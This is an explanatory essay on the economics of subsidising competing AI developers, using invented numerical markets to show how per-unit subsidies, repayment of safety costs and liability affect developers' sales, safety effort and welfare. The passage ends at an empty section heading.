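# Government Subsidies to Competing AI Developers and Their Effect on Safety

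## The players, the kinds of support and the order of moves

A subsidy is money, or something worth money, that a government gives to a private activity to increase it. Governments subsidise artificial intelligence when they lend developers computing power, help pay for data centres or promise to buy AI products. Economists developed the theory of subsidies to rival firms mostly for exports and polluting industries, and a small literature now applies it to AI. As with any subsidy, one question is whether the extra output is worth the cost to taxpayers. A second question, specific to dangerous products, is whether the support leads competing developers to spend more or less on preventing harm.

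The models have four kinds of player: a regulator, developers, customers and outsiders. The regulator represents the government and chooses the support. Developers build AI systems and sell access to them. There are few developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists six leading AI and chip companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Customers buy access to the systems. Outsiders are not part of the sale but may still be harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people whose likeness appears in intimate images that someone made with an AI system without their consent.

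### Too little safety and too few sales

A hypothetical market shows what goes wrong without any support. Two developers sell the same AI service by the month, and each unit (one month of service) costs 30 dollars to provide. Each developer also spends x dollars per unit on safety, and the expected harm per unit (the chance of an accident times its cost) is h(x) = 100/x dollars. Raising safety spending from 5 to 10 dollars therefore cuts expected harm from 20 to 10 dollars. Each developer bears a share φ = 1/4 of the harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost reputation.

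The developer minimizes its own cost, x + φh(x), by setting safety spending at x = 5. Another dollar of safety spending would prevent about four dollars of harm, but the developer would have borne only a quarter of that harm, so it has no financial reason to spend more.

Efficient safety effort is the level at which the last dollar spent on safety prevents one dollar of harm, whoever would have suffered it. This condition is −h′(x) = 1, which here gives x = 10. The developer stops earlier, where −φh′(x) = 1. If the developer pays for safety once, when it trains a model, the same spending protects all q units it sells, so the efficient condition becomes −qh′(x) = 1 and bigger sellers should spend more.

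In AI, φ is probably well below one, for several reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that private incentives to invest in safety weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Even when harms are very large, a company cannot lose more than it owns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a fine due only after an existential catastrophe deters nobody, because no one would be left to pay it, so developers would have to post the money before deployment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already pushes AI firms' care below the efficient level, and that their concern for their own survival lowers it further when losses are rare and extreme. Developers also endanger one another. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, but each lab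 weighs only its own part of that loss.

Competing firms do not always underspend on safety, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on top of one provider's AI model. Accidents raise those firms' costs, and a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may still spend too little, because it cannot collect the full value of its safety work. The result is limited because the paper leaves out catastrophes and joint profit ignores the effects on customers and outsiders.

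A market with a few large sellers has a second defect. Each seller knows that extra sales push down the price of everything it sells, so it stops while customers would still pay more than another unit costs. Suppose customers in the invented market buy Q million units when the price is 100 − Q dollars. A developer's private cost per unit is 40 dollars: 30 for the service, 5 for safety and 5 for its share of the harm. If the two developers compete by choosing how much to sell, each sells 20 million units and the price is 60 dollars. Outsiders bear another 15 dollars of harm per unit, so society's cost is 55 dollars. Customers value the last unit at 60 dollars, which is more than it costs society, so total sales of 40 million are too low. At this level of safety they should be 45 million.

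Market power reduces developers' sales, while harm they don't pay for increases them. If each unit had done outsiders 25 dollars of harm instead of 15, the same two developers would have sold too much. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate 2005) surveys the literature on polluting firms with market power, which goes back to the 1960s.

A developer decides separately how safe to make each unit and how many units to sell. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a classic paper on accident law, makes the same separation for drivers, who choose both how carefully to drive and how much. A driver who must pay for every loss has reason to get both right. A developer that pays for only a quarter of the losses lacks that incentive, and in the invented market it gets both wrong. The first best, the outcome a planner counting every benefit and harm would choose, is 10 dollars of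 safety per unit and sales of 50 million units.

### What the regulator is trying to maximise

Welfare, W, adds up the gains and losses of everyone in the story:

W = CS + Π − (1 − φ)h(x)Q − λG

CS is consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay. Π is the developers' profit before any support. The third term is outside harm. G is the government's total spending on support, and λ is the cost of public funds, which is what society loses, beyond the dollar itself, when the government raises a dollar. The dollar drops out of the sum because the developer gains what the taxpayer gives up, but λ remains because taxes discourage work and trade. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995), a survey of subsidies to rival exporters, cites estimates that a dollar of public money costs society between 1.17 and 1.56 dollars, which puts λ between 0.17 and 0.56.

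Without support, the invented market yields 800 million dollars of consumer surplus, 800 million of profit and 600 million of outside harm, so welfare is 1 billion. The first best would yield 1.25 billion. Support could therefore add at most 250 million dollars, before counting the cost of raising the money.

Small choices in this definition matter. The developer's profit already includes its own share of the harm, so the definition subtracts only the rest as outside harm. Tsoy avoids double counting in the same way, by subtracting only the harm that firms' fines do not cover. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports welfare before deducting what the government spends on the subsidy, so a subsidy that changed nobody's behaviour would still appear to raise welfare by its full amount. Brander notes that a government that cares only about its own residents would leave out profits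 that go to foreign shareholders. What is best for the developers jointly is a different target from welfare. Gan uses it as a benchmark for racing labs and warns that it omits consumer surplus and losses outside the labs.

The formula also needs a money value for harm, including deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a willingness to pay 100,000 dollars per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of dying, or 10 million dollars per life. At that value, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios Jones considers, even with no weight on future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is smaller will get a smaller h(x) and a lower efficient effort, but the definition of efficiency stays the same.

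### Five kinds of support

Forms of support differ in which of a developer's decisions they change at the margin, by making the next unit of something cheaper or more rewarding.

| Kind of support | What the government does | Decision it changes at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per unit deployed | Pays s for each unit the developer sells | How much to sell, or what price to charge |
| Cheaper compute | Lowers the price of computing power, whatever its use | How much compute to buy |
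| Help with capacity or investment | Pays part of the cost of data centres or research | How much to build or research before selling |
| Repayment of safety costs | Pays back a share σ of safety spending | How much to spend on safety |
| Lump sum | Pays a fixed amount, whatever the developer does | None, though it can decide whether the developer enters or stays in the market |

The first row and the last differ in the same way as a charge per unit and a flat charge. In Tsoy's model, a provider that charges by the token (the small piece of text in which AI firms meter use) raises its customers' cost per unit and so reduces their output, while a flat subscription does not change their output. Repaying safety costs closely resembles subsidizing clean-up in pollution policy. Martin-Herran and Rubio show that a tax on production, combined with a subsidy to firms' clean-up effort or clean-up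 costs, can bring a polluting oligopoly to the efficient outcome.

Cheaper compute is the hardest kind of support to classify, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that, on one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A lower price does not steer the extra compute towards safety, and it can increase or reduce safety overall. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competition between similar developers and finds that more expensive compute promotes safety if and only if performance scales faster than safety does.

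### Solving the game from the end

In a two-stage subsidy game, the regulator sets the subsidy first. The developers see it and then choose their actions simultaneously. Economists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out how the developers would respond to each possible subsidy, then find the one that leads to the best result.

Brander gives the example of a multinational deciding whether to build a plant in the only country that would suit it. The plant would be worth 10 to the firm and 10 to the country. The firm asks for a subsidy of 5 and says it will not build without it. If the government believes this, it pays, and the firm ends up with 15 and the country with 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither would gain by acting differently given what it expects of the other. But if the government refused, the firm would still build, since it would get 10 from building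 and 0 from walking away. A government that reasons backwards from that last move sees that the threat is empty, offers nothing and gets the plant anyway. The same reasoning applies to any safety test that a developer would run without being paid for it.

Models of AI development often have more than two steps. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets a minimum level of safety investment, then the developer of a general-purpose system invests, and then specialists who adapt the system invest. In Tsoy's model, a provider chooses its safety spending and then bargains over fees with the firms that use its AI model. Those firms then choose their own safety spending and, finally, their output. This model is also solved backward, starting from output.

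### Two ways to compete

In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each developer commits to an amount and the market sets the price. This is a reasonable model when developers must have their capacity in place before they can sell. In the invented market, a developer does best to sell half the difference between 60 million and its rival's sales, which is 20 million if the rival sells 20 million and 15 million if the rival sells 30 million. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, because each developer wants to sell less when the other sells more. A per-unit subsidy to only one of them therefore raises its sales and reduces its rival's. Total sales still rise, as Brander shows, and the price falls.

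In price competition, or Bertrand competition, developers post prices and customers decide how much to buy. If the services are identical, each developer gains by undercutting any rival price above cost, and in the invented market the price falls to the private cost of 40 dollars. Sales rise to 60 million units and market power disappears, but outsiders still bear 15 dollars of harm on every unit, and welfare is 900 million dollars, less than the 1 billion under quantity competition. If the services differ, some customers stay loyal and prices remain above cost. When one developer raises its price, the other then normally gains by raising its own, which makes prices strategic complements.

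So with safety fixed at 5 dollars a unit, the regulator would want to encourage sales in the first case and discourage them in the second. Export subsidies have a well-known reversal of the same kind. According to Brander, a government that backs its own firm against a foreign rival in a third country's market should subsidise exports if the firms compete in quantities and tax them if they compete in prices. That government cares only about its own country's income, so its rule does not apply directly to a regulator who also counts customers and outsiders. But Brander's practical worry still applies, because it is hard to know which kind of competition an industry has, and a government that guesses wrong may subsidise when it should tax, or the reverse.

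### What the regulator knows and can promise

The basic models assume that the regulator knows demand, the developers' costs and how they compete. The AI versions assume it also knows how fast safety spending reduces harm and how much of the harm the developers bear. Brander counts this need for information among the major objections to the whole theory. Developers know these things better than any government does, and they have reason to misreport them. In the export model, a firm with lower costs merits a larger subsidy, so firms would like to appear to have lower costs than they do. Repaying safety costs also tempts developers to report ordinary development work as safety work. An auditor would struggle to catch this because, as Gan observes, safety research is hard to tell from capability research and can itself advance capability.

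The other large assumption is that the regulator can commit to its support now and will not change it later. Brander uses a numerical game to show why this matters. A government gets 0 if it stays out and 2 if it intervenes and keeps its word. Once the firms have acted on the promise, the government could get 3 by withdrawing the support. But firms that foresee the withdrawal behave as if there were no support, so the government gets 0.

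Subsidies also cause problems if firms set their prices before the government sets the subsidy. Brander recounts a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank telling Congress that exporters such as Boeing credibly committed to their prices before the bank decided how much to subsidise the sale. In a model of that situation, which assumes no extra cost to raising public money, the government adds a dollar of subsidy for every dollar the firm adds to its price, so the firm's best price is infinite unless its mark-up is capped.

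## How a per-unit subsidy corrects output

Suppose for now that AI systems harm no third parties, and that the government sets its support before the developers act and sticks to it. The market's only fault is then that each developer sells too little, because it wants to keep the price up. A per-unit subsidy can remove that fault entirely. Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on what it costs to raise the money and whose gains the government takes into account.

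### The size of the subsidy

Take a developer that sells q units at a price p. Each unit costs it c, and the government pays it s per unit, so its profit is (p − c + s)q. One more sale brings in p − c + s. But the extra unit also pushes the price down by a small amount, b, and the developer loses b on each of the q units it was selling anyway. (Economists call b the slope of the firm's inverse demand, the line that gives the price for each level of sales.) The developer stops expanding where the gain equals the loss:

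p − c + s = bq

Without a subsidy, the price therefore ends up bq above cost. An efficient price equals cost, because then everyone who values a unit at more than it costs to provide gets one. Setting p = c in the equation leaves

s = bq

So the right subsidy per unit equals the loss on existing sales that made the developer hold back output. If demand is curved, the same rule holds, with b as the slope of the demand curve at the point where the market ends up.

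In this formula, q is the quantity the developer sells at the efficient outcome. That is more than it sells today, so a regulator who uses today's sales will set the subsidy too low. Another version of the formula uses only figures a competition authority might have. As a fraction of the price, the subsidy should equal the developer's market share divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which total sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent), both measured at the efficient outcome.

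In the invented market from the previous section, two developers choose how much to sell, the price is 100 − Q dollars (so b = 1), and each unit costs 40 dollars. With a subsidy of s dollars per unit, each developer does best by selling (60 + s − its rival's sales)/2 million units. Since the developers are alike, they sell the same amount, q = (60 + s)/3 million units each, which is 20 million without a subsidy. Price equals cost when each sells 30 million, for a total of 60 million, so the rule gives s = 30 dollars. Substituting s = 30 into the formula for q also gives 30 million.

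| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per developer (millions) | 20 | 30 |
| Price (dollars) | 60 | 40 |
| Consumer surplus (million dollars) | 800 | 1,800 |
| Profit before support (million dollars) | 800 | 0 |
| **Welfare (million dollars)** | **1,600** | **1,800** |
| Government payment (million dollars) | 0 | 1,800 |
| Profit after support (million dollars) | 800 | 1,800 |

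Customers gain 1,000 million dollars, and the developers gain the same amount, which more than doubles their profit. Taxpayers lose 1,800 million. The government therefore has to spend nine times the net gain of 200 million.

The developers in this market decide only how much to sell. If they also invest in research beforehand, an output subsidy alone can't achieve the first-best outcome, so Leahy and Neary add a research subsidy in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*.

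### When developers set prices

Price competition changes the slope. Leahy and Neary (2010), in *Oligopoly and Trade*, use a demand system that makes the comparison easy. A firm that sells x units against a rival selling y gets the price

p = a − b(x + ey)

where e measures how similar the two products are. At e = 0 they are unrelated, and at e = 1 they are identical.

A firm that chooses its quantity takes the rival's quantity as given, so selling one more unit lowers its own price by b, as before. A firm that chooses its price takes the rival's price as given. Cutting its price draws some of the rival's customers, so it needs only a smaller cut to sell one more unit. It therefore faces a flatter slope, b(1 − e²), and can charge only a smaller mark-up. The corrective subsidy is still the slope times output, so s = b(1 − e²)q.

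In the invented market (a = 100, b = 1, cost 40), each developer's efficient sales are 60/(1 + e) million. The per-unit subsidy that achieves this is 60/(1 + e) dollars if the developers choose quantities and 60(1 − e) dollars if they choose prices.

| Similarity of the products, e | Subsidy under quantity competition | Subsidy under price competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
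| 0.9 | 31.6 | 6 |
| 1 (identical) | 30 | 0 |

When the products are unrelated, each developer has a monopoly, and it makes no difference whether it chooses a price or a quantity. As the products become more alike, the subsidy needed under price competition falls to zero. If they are identical, undercutting brings the price down to cost, and welfare is 1,800 million dollars without a subsidy. If the government paid 10 dollars a unit, competition would lower the price to 30 dollars, and customers would buy 10 million more units. Each of those units would cost 40 dollars to produce but be worth less than that to the customer, so welfare would fall to 1,750 million dollars.

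Brander describes how, when the products are identical, a single number measuring how hard the firms compete can cover all these cases. The mark-up and the corrective subsidy both equal bq times this number, which is 0 for price competition, 1 for quantity competition, and the number of firms for a perfect cartel. Two developers in a cartel would need a subsidy of 60 dollars a unit, so a government that follows the rule pays most to the firms that compete least. Brander notes that economists can estimate the number from industry data, though values between the standard cases do not correspond to any properly specified game.

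### What the money costs

So far λ, the cost of public funds, has been zero. Customers value Q million units at 100Q − Q²/2 million dollars, and providing them costs 40Q, so with a positive λ welfare in the invented market is

W = 60Q − Q²/2 − λsQ

With the full subsidy of 30 dollars, the first two terms come to 1,800 and the payment sQ is also 1,800. Welfare is therefore 1,800 − 1,800λ, which is less than the 1,600 available with no subsidy once λ exceeds 200/1,800, or about 0.11.

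A smaller subsidy might still be worthwhile, depending on λ. A subsidy of one dollar per unit raises total sales by two thirds of a million units. Customers value each extra unit at about 60 dollars and it costs 40 dollars to make, so the gain is about 13.3 million dollars. But the government pays the dollar on every unit sold, including the 40 million the developers would have sold anyway, and raising that money wastes 40λ million dollars. The gain and the waste are equal at λ = 1/3, so above that value even the first dollar of subsidy makes society worse off.

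Below one third, the best subsidy is the one at which another dollar would gain as much as it wastes. Total sales are Q = 40 + 2s/3, so the value of an extra unit over its cost has fallen to 20 − 2s/3, and another dollar of subsidy gains two thirds of that. The payment sQ grows by 40 + 4s/3. Setting the gain equal to the waste:

(2/3)(20 − 2s/3) = λ(40 + 4s/3)

and solving for s gives

s = 30(1 − 3λ)/(1 + 3λ)

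At λ = 0.2 this is 30 × 0.4/1.6, or 7.5 dollars.

| Waste per dollar raised, λ | Best subsidy (dollars) | Welfare with the best subsidy | Welfare with the full 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 1,675 | 1,620 |
| 0.17 | 9.7 | 1,632 | 1,494 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 1,620 | 1,440 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

At 0.17, the bottom of the range that Brander cites, the best subsidy is less than a third of the textbook one and raises welfare by 2 percent. Over the upper part of the range, the formula gives a negative subsidy, which is a tax. If other taxes are wasteful enough, the revenue from taxing developers is worth having even though the tax reduces sales that were already too low.

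Much of this waste comes from paying for sales that would have happened anyway. Suppose the government paid the 30 dollars only on sales above 20 million per developer. The developers would still expand to 30 million each, because the reward for an extra unit is the same, but the subsidy would cost 600 million dollars instead of 1,800 million. At λ = 0.2, welfare would be 1,680 million dollars, more than any flat subsidy can achieve. But the regulator has to know what each developer would have sold without help. If it uses last year's sales as the baseline, developers have a reason to sell less this year to lower next year's baseline.

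The sizes of these effects are specific to one invented market, but their direction is general. In *Revenue-constrained strategic trade and industrial policy*, Neary and Leahy (2004) study exporters over several periods and prove that the best total payment always falls as public money becomes more costly. They also describe two situations in which a government would pay more than the standard formula implies: when the firm would not enter the market without extra profit and the government cannot give it a lump sum, and when the government wants political contributions as well as welfare.

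### Subsidies against foreign rivals

Much of the theory of subsidies to rival firms comes from a different setting, in which both the rival and the customers are foreign. Brander and Spencer published the best-known version in 1985. In it, one home firm and one foreign firm sell in a third country. The home government sets a subsidy per unit exported, and then both firms choose their quantities. Since no customers live at home, the government cares only about the home firm's profit minus the subsidy.

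It may seem that such a government could gain nothing from a subsidy, since the money only moves from its taxpayers to its firm. But the subsidy changes what the rival does. For linear demand, Brander gives the best subsidy as

s = a/4 − c/2 + c*/4

where c is the home firm's unit cost and c* the foreign firm's. With the invented market's numbers it is 15 dollars. The home firm then sells 30 million units instead of 20 million, the foreign firm cuts back from 20 million to 15 million, and the price falls from 60 to 55 dollars. Before counting the subsidy, the home firm's profit rises from 400 to 450 million dollars. The foreign firm's profit falls from 400 to 225 million.

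The home firm could not have done this by itself, because the whole gain comes from the government's ability to commit. If the firm announced that it would sell 30 million units, and the rival believed it and cut back to 15 million, the home firm would then do better to sell only 22.5 million. The rival would foresee this and ignore the announcement. With a government subsidy of 15 dollars a unit, selling 30 million is the home firm's best response, so the rival has to take it seriously.

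The foreign government can reason the same way. If both governments subsidise, each settles on 12 dollars per unit, each firm sells 24 million units, and each country earns 288 million dollars instead of the 400 million it would have earned if neither had subsidised. A country that stopped alone would earn only 256 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the two exporting countries, and customers in the third country benefit.

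### Why price competition reverses the advice

The advice to tax exporters that compete on price comes from Eaton and Grossman's *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986), in which firms choose prices instead of quantities. The government again makes a commitment that its firm can't, this time to a higher price. The home firm would like to charge a little more if its rival responded by doing the same, but it can't credibly promise to, because once the rival had raised its price the home firm would gain by lowering its own. An export tax raises the firm's cost per unit and makes the higher price its best choice. The tax revenue stays in the country, so the country as a whole loses nothing by collecting it.

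In the earlier demand system, with e = 0.5 and a cost of 40 dollars, each firm charges 60 dollars and earns 533 million without intervention. The best export tax, about 2.70 dollars a unit, raises the home firm's price to about 61.40 dollars, the foreign firm's price to about 60.40, and the home country's income to 536 million. The foreign firm pays no tax and gains more than the home country, earning 553 million. If the firms chose quantities instead of prices, with everything else unchanged, the best policy would be a subsidy of about 3.20 dollars a unit.

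Both gains are under half a percent of the firm's profit. When products are only moderately alike, the rival's response has little effect on the home firm, so there is little to gain by changing it. Eaton and Grossman also found that the government should do nothing in an intermediate case, where each firm correctly predicts how its rival will respond. Each firm then already accounts for that response in its own decision, so intervention would not help.

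The reversal from subsidy to tax applies to exports. If a government's own citizens buy the product, the government also has the ordinary reason to intervene, which is to bring the price closer to cost. Price competition then makes the subsidy smaller but does not turn it into a tax.

### Backing the stronger firm

In Brander's formula, every extra dollar of the home firm's unit cost reduces the best subsidy by 50 cents, which is awkward for most industrial policy. If the rival's unit cost is 40 dollars, the best subsidy is 20 dollars when the home firm's cost is 30 dollars, but only 10 when it is 50. The subsidy works by making the rival cut output, which supports the price, and a home firm with low costs earns that higher price on more units. Without a subsidy, the home firm would sell 26.7 million units if its unit cost were 30 dollars and 13.3 million if it were 50.

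Neary (1994), in *Cost Asymmetries in International Subsidy Games*, analyzed this case with costly public funds and found that subsidies were the best policy only when the cost of funds was surprisingly low. Where subsidies were still justified, they should have been larger for firms with lower costs. In the invented market, the limit on λ is again one third. Each dollar of per-unit subsidy leads the rival to sell a third of a million fewer units, which adds a third of a dollar to the price of every unit the home firm sells, while the government wastes λ dollars on each of those units. At λ = 0.2, the best export subsidy drops from 15 dollars to 3.75. In a 1991 version of the paper, Neary concluded that the arguments for export subsidies apply only to firms that would be highly profitable without them.

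Neary takes the cost difference as given. Pires, in *Losers, Winners and Prisoner's Dilemma in International Subsidy Wars*, lets it depend on what the firms and governments do, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Governments have a greater incentive to support the weaker firm, because support can turn it into the stronger one. Pires illustrates this with Airbus and Boeing. So a government deciding which AI developer to support would have to know whether a cost gap is fixed or whether its money could close it, as a weak firm will naturally claim.

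Supporting one firm or industry can also take inputs away from others. Brander describes a model by Dixit and Grossman in which several export industries draw on the same fixed pool of scientists. When one firm expands, it hires scientists away from another, so the profit won from foreigners in one industry is lost in another. In the extreme case, where the industries are similar and all receive the same subsidy rate, the country gains nothing. Leahy and Neary point out that the money goes to the scientists as higher pay. Any other input in fixed supply would have the same effect.

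### Whose welfare counts

Much of the difference between the subsidies above comes from whose gains the government counts. If firms in the invented market compete on quantity and raising public funds has no added cost, a government that counts only its own residents' gains should act as follows.

| Where the developers are | Where the customers are | Best policy per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at home | At home | Subsidy of 30 dollars |
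| One at home, one abroad | At home | Subsidy of 60 dollars to the home developer |
| One at home, one abroad | In a third country | Subsidy of 15 dollars to the home developer |
| Both at home | Abroad | Tax of 15 dollars |
| Both abroad | At home | Tax of 15 dollars |

Demand, costs and the way the firms compete are the same in every row. The 60-dollar subsidy is so large because it both brings the price down to cost and drives the foreign developer out of the market, so that no profit leaves the country. It would cost taxpayers 3.6 billion dollars, and it would be far smaller if the calculation assumed a realistic cost of public funds. When both developers are domestic and every customer is foreign, the government wants a higher price, so it taxes the developers to keep them from competing away profits from foreign customers.

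A subsidy that one country pays for its own benefit can still help another. Kohler and Moore (2002), in *Domestic Welfare Effects of Foreign Strategic Trade Policies*, consider a country that has its own customers and producer and does not intervene in imports. When firms compete on quantity, a larger foreign export subsidy raises that country's welfare as long as the price there is above the foreign firm's cost. In the invented market, a foreign subsidy of 15 dollars would cost the home developer 175 million dollars of profit but save home customers 212.5 million.

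The best subsidy depends on who owns the developers as well as where the developers and customers are. Suppose both developers and all the customers are at home, as in the first row, but foreigners own some of the shares and the government does not count their dividends. Part of every subsidy dollar then goes abroad. If foreigners own a fifth of the shares, the best subsidy falls from 30 dollars to 15. If they own half, it is zero, even with no cost of public funds.

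## Why safety needs a second instrument

The subsidy s = bq is enough when developers decide only how much to sell. If their product can hurt people, they must also decide how safe to make it, and a payment per sale affects that decision only indirectly.

### Two payments for two decisions

Suppose each developer buys safety effort once, when it trains a model, and that effort protects everyone the model reaches. It buys x units of effort at t dollars each. Every unit it sells still carries expected harm h(x), of which the developer bears the share φ. The government pays s on each sale and repays the share σ of the safety bill, so the developer's profit is

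(p − c + s − φh(x))q − (1 − σ)tx

The government fixes both payments first, and the developers then choose output and safety together. Leahy and Neary, in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, call this order of moves full commitment. (Developers that choose safety before output have a further motive, which is to take sales from one another.)

The developer expands sales by the rule of the previous section, and it buys safety until the last unit of effort saves it as much as it pays:

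p − c + s − φh(x) = bq

−φh′(x)q = (1 − σ)t

A planner would count all of the harm and all of the safety bill:

p = c + h(x)

−h′(x)q = t

Putting the planner's conditions into the developer's gives the two payments:

s = bq − (1 − φ)h(x)

σ = 1 − φ

The first instrument is the old subsidy minus the harm one unit does to outsiders. The second makes the developer pay the same share of the cost of safety as it receives of the benefit, so it chooses the same x as the planner. This follows the Tinbergen rule that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has faults to correct. *Environmental Policies within Cournot Oligopoly* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar result for quantity competition, where combining linear taxes with subsidies can achieve the best possible welfare.

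### What each payment does alone

The two developers again compete in quantities at a price of 100 − Q dollars, and each unit costs 30 dollars to provide. This time expected harm per unit is h(x) = 20/x dollars, a unit of safety effort costs 150 million dollars, and φ is one half.

The planner would have each developer sell 30 million units with effort x = 2. Harm is then 10 dollars per unit, and the price of 40 dollars covers both the service and the harm. One more unit of effort would prevent about 30 × 20/2² = 150 million dollars of harm, which is what it costs. The formulas give s = 30 − 5 = 25 dollars and σ = 0.5.

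| | No support | s = 25 only | σ = 0.5 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per developer (millions) | 20.5 | 29.3 | 21.4 | 30 |
| Safety effort per developer, x | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 2 |
| Harm per unit (dollars) | 17.1 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 10 |
| Total harm (million dollars) | 701 | 838 | 506 | 600 |
| Government payment (million dollars) | 0 | 1,464 | 253 | 1,800 |
| **Welfare (million dollars)** | **977** | **1,127** | **1,065** | **1,200** |

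The sales subsidy on its own makes the product safer. A developer with more customers benefits more from each unit of safety effort, so it puts in about 20 percent more. But its sales grow by 43 percent, which exposes more people to harm, so total harm rises by 20 percent. Welfare still rises, because customers value the extra service at more than its cost plus the added harm.

Total harm rises with sales if each further unit of safety effort removes a smaller fraction of the remaining harm than the unit before. If every unit removed the same fraction, the extra effort would exactly cancel the extra exposure. Tsoy assumes that the fraction shrinks because, following the scaling laws of machine learning, the harm from accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data. The 20/x in the example uses a power of one. With a power of two, a 43 percent increase in sales would raise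 total harm by about 13 percent.

The sales subsidy improves safety only because the developer pays for safety once rather than for each unit. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) describes the standard legal model, in which safety adds to the cost of every unit and the firm's choice of x doesn't depend on how much it sells. In that model, a sales subsidy would leave each unit as dangerous as before, and harm would grow in proportion to sales.

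Repaying half of developers' safety costs has a much larger effect on safety than the sales subsidy and costs about a sixth as much. It also leads to less total harm than the two payments together, because developers sell 17 million fewer units. The first best does not minimize harm, and a regulator who cared only about harm would repay safety costs without subsidizing sales.

The cost of raising public money supports the same conclusion. If raising a dollar wastes 17 cents, the low end of the range Brander cites, making both payments reduces welfare to 894 million dollars, below its level with no support. With repayment alone, welfare is 1,022 million dollars.

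### When the sales payment becomes a tax

The payment s is a subsidy when the mark-up bq exceeds the outside harm per unit, and a tax when the mark-up is smaller than that harm. In the example, the mark-up is 30 dollars at the efficient output, and s would still be a subsidy of 20 dollars even if developers bore none of the harm.

Stronger competition can reverse the sign. Take the earlier invented market in which safety cost x dollars on every unit, harm was 100/x and developers bore a quarter of it. Repaying part of a cost per unit also makes each sale cheaper, so the government has to deduct that repayment as well:

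s = bq − (1 − φ)h(x) − σx

At the efficient outcome, harm and safety spending are both 10 dollars a unit and each developer sells 25 million units. Under quantity competition, s is a subsidy of 25 − 7.5 − 7.5 = 10 dollars. If the services are identical and the developers compete on price, there is no mark-up to offset, so s is a tax of 15 dollars. In both cases, the government would repay three quarters of safety spending.

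A tax may be easier to defend than a subsidy. Martin-Herran and Rubio note that regulatory agencies could see a production subsidy as anticompetitive, although its purpose is to undo the effects of market power.

### Two developers, two safety bills

The benchmark of 1,200 million dollars assumes two developers. Each spends 300 million on safety, and where they face the same problems, society pays twice for the same solutions. A planner who could serve the whole market from one developer would sell 63 million units with x = 2.9. Safety spending would fall from 600 to 435 million dollars, and welfare would be 1,556 million. That welfare figure excludes anything customers gain from having a choice, and someone would have to make the single developer act as a planner would.

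The payments may also change the number of developers. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) studies firms too small to affect the price. When the number of firms is fixed, a tax on output and a subsidy for safety achieve the optimum. When firms can enter freely, the wrong number enter under this policy because a firm's total payment differs from the expected harm it causes. Fines for accidents, combined with a payment or charge for safety, lead to both the right number of firms and the right behaviour.

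### When the regulator cannot see safety effort

A government that can't verify safety spending can't repay it, so it can use only s. In the example, the best s is then about 26 dollars, slightly more than the 25 dollars with repayment. Each unit is more dangerous without repayment, so deducting the outside harm would lower s to 22.6 dollars. But each extra sale also leads developers to buy safety that protects outsiders, which adds back 3.6 dollars. Even so, welfare reaches only 1,127 million dollars, and no choice of s can make up the remaining 73 million.

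A government could instead subsidise something else. Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, discuss pollution that a government can't tax directly because it involves no market transaction. The government can instead tax output or income and subsidise a clean alternative that people buy. For AI, it might subsidise tests that developers buy from outside firms, because those purchases are invoiced. This would help only to the extent that the tests reduce harm.

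Another option is to charge developers for harm after it happens. If they pay for all of it, φ is one, repayment is unnecessary and s returns to bq. The regulator then has to observe accidents and trace them to a developer, but it doesn't have to observe effort. Courts could get the same effect by raising damages. Where developers pay for half the harm, courts would have to double the award.

The charge works only if developers expect it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) assumes that AI developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society and that the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Under these assumptions, taxes on harm don't achieve the first-best outcome. In the example, a developer that faced the full charge but believed harm was half its true size would buy 29 percent too little safety at any given output. Repaying safety costs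 has the same weakness, because the right σ depends on how much harm the developer thinks it will have to pay for. The paper proposes that the regulator either approve a system or require a trial on a limited number of users, then allow or forbid full release based on the results.

Repayment is also very sensitive to errors in the regulator's estimate of φ when developers bear little of the harm. If φ is 0.50 and the regulator believes it is 0.55, it repays 45 percent of the safety bill and effort falls about 5 percent short at a given output. If φ is 0.05 and the regulator believes it is 0.10, the same five-point mistake leaves effort 29 percent short. At φ = 0, the government pays the whole bill under the formula, so the developer has no financial reason to choose any particular x.

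### What customers notice

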